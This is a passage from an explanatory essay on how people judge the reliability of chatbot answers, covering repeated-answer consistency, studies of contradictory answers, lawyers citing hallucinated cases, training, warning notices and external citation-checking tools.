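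The researchers showed people ten answers to make it visible that chance affects what the model says. Five participants saw answers about whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, all of which correctly agreed on the main point. One participant said that after getting the same main answer every time, they "wouldn't even check Google". Another took the agreement to mean that the model might be "drawing from a reliable source or database", so for this person the display supported the idea of a database instead of showing the role of chance.

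Swoopes and colleagues warn against treating consistency as a stand-in for accuracy, and ask what would happen if the model gave the wrong answer more often than the right one. This happens with their own logic puzzle. Keira and Clarissa have brothers, Olive has a sister, Keira is the eldest in her family, and the other two are the youngest in theirs. The puzzle asks who has an elder brother. The answer must be Clarissa, but eight of the ten answers the paper prints begin by naming Keira, so anyone who went with the majority would have got it wrong. Two of those eight then add that Clarissa has an elder brother, without seeming to settle the contradiction.

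### Why ten matching answers can all be wrong

Asking one model the same question ten times is a bit like buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true, an example Wittgenstein imagined in *Philosophical Investigations*. Disagreement among the answers is a useful warning, but agreement shows only that the model is very likely to give that answer. This may be because the answer is true, or because of a common mistake in the training text or a quirk in how the model processes words.

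Suppose a model gets 100 questions. It almost always answers 80 correctly, almost always gives the same wrong answer to 8, and is equally likely to give a right or wrong answer to the other 12. A single answer is right 86% of the time. If you ask each question ten times and trust only the answers that match every time, the 12 inconsistent questions nearly always drop out, and about 91% of the answers you trust (80 of 88) are right. That improvement is useful, but asking a hundred times instead of ten won't expose the 8 wrong answers that remain, and it may well make you more confident in them.

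*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) gives two simple examples with GPT-4o, an older model. The model would confidently answer that "strawberry" contains two Rs, when it contains three. When asked for a random number between 1 and 10, it might choose 7 more than 60% of the time, so most of its answers would match even though no answer was the correct one.

To find the eight wrong answers, you need evidence that doesn't come from the same model, such as the word "strawberry" itself, a court's records or a person who was there.

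### When two answers disagree

A larger study, *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024), examined how readers respond to contradictory answers. The researchers collected 60 pairs of answers from ChatGPT 3.5 and sorted their inconsistencies into five types. The most common was a change only in wording. They then tested the most serious type, in which the main answers differed, in an experiment with 252 people.

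Participants read one, two or three passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. The researchers edited the passages to be otherwise alike, and a pilot study suggested that only about a fifth of people would know or guess the answer beforehand. Participants then answered three comprehension questions and rated the AI's capabilities.

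People who read contradictory passages rated the AI as less capable and scored higher on comprehension than people whose passages agreed. Their loss of trust came with closer reading, so it seems to have been more than a general turn against AI. Both effects were stronger with two passages than with three. When the researchers calculated how the results would change with the AI model's accuracy, two passages became more helpful as the model improved, while three lowered both the ratings and the comprehension scores, perhaps because reading a third passage is too much work.

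This is better evidence for showing a second answer than the 19 interviews, but it comes from one question and a reading test. Lee and colleagues didn't ask people to make a decision that mattered to them. A second answer also doesn't help when both answers are wrong in the same way, because the reader sees no contradiction.

### Publicity, training and notices

When the *Mata* story broke in 2023, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) suspected that it would spread widely and "hopefully inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake. Two years later, he called that naive. The story did spread, but lawyers kept citing invented cases in court filings. More might have done so without the story, but nobody can measure that.

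Training may not be enough either. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who led the subcommittee on AI at his firm, which had adopted rules for using the technology and given training to over 200 members of staff. He still filed a document with quotations that didn't exist, and when he learned of the problem, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 himself. One lawyer's conduct can't show that training fails, and lawyers misquoted cases long before AI.

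A proper trial of training would check whether people reject more wrong answers without also rejecting more right ones. Allison Chen and colleagues came close with an experiment on short videos, but the videos barely changed how people used a chatbot's answers. A good course might do more than a few minutes of video. Whether students use chatbots less afterwards would be a poor measure of its success. In Tully's studies, people who know more about AI are already less keen on it, but that doesn't mean they know which answers to doubt.

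A fixed notice that a chatbot can make mistakes works like the second row of the table above, since it appears under every answer. It might still prompt a reader to check something important, but that helps only if the reader has a way to check.

### Checks from outside the model

Lawyers can check a citation with a free tool from the Free Law Project, a non-profit, which finds the case the citation points to. Hicks, who writes for the organisation, explains that developers can also check every citation in a document at once against a collection of more than 18 million. These lookups catch cases that don't exist, but a careful reader still has to check whether a real case supports the argument. Finding out whether a later court has overturned a decision requires a separate tool called a citator, and it takes a lawyer who knows the client to spot that a brief has given away a good argument.

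Errors that are harder to spot may matter more as models improve. Hicks cites recent tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that the client didn't need to give up, or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. A lawyer who has learned only that "ChatGPT invents cases" might stop checking after seeing that every case in the brief is real.

Companies can also make the mistaken picture more accurate by connecting the model to a real database, as the Free Law Project lets users do with its records. This reduces hallucinations but doesn't eliminate them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research tools with such a connection still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, though those tools are no longer new. A model may also give a bad source too much weight. In tests of 13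 models up to GPT-5, Ashkinaze and colleagues told each model that a named news outlet had given a different answer from its own. How far the models changed their answers was almost unrelated to the outlet's reliability, and newer and larger models did no better.

Outside checks work for people with all sorts of ideas about AI. A clerk who thinks ChatGPT is a database can still run a list of citations through a lookup tool and delete the ones it can't find. But the clerk has to accept the result. Schwartz looked up *Varghese* and found nothing, but he cited it anyway because he thought ChatGPT was a search engine and couldn't invent a case.
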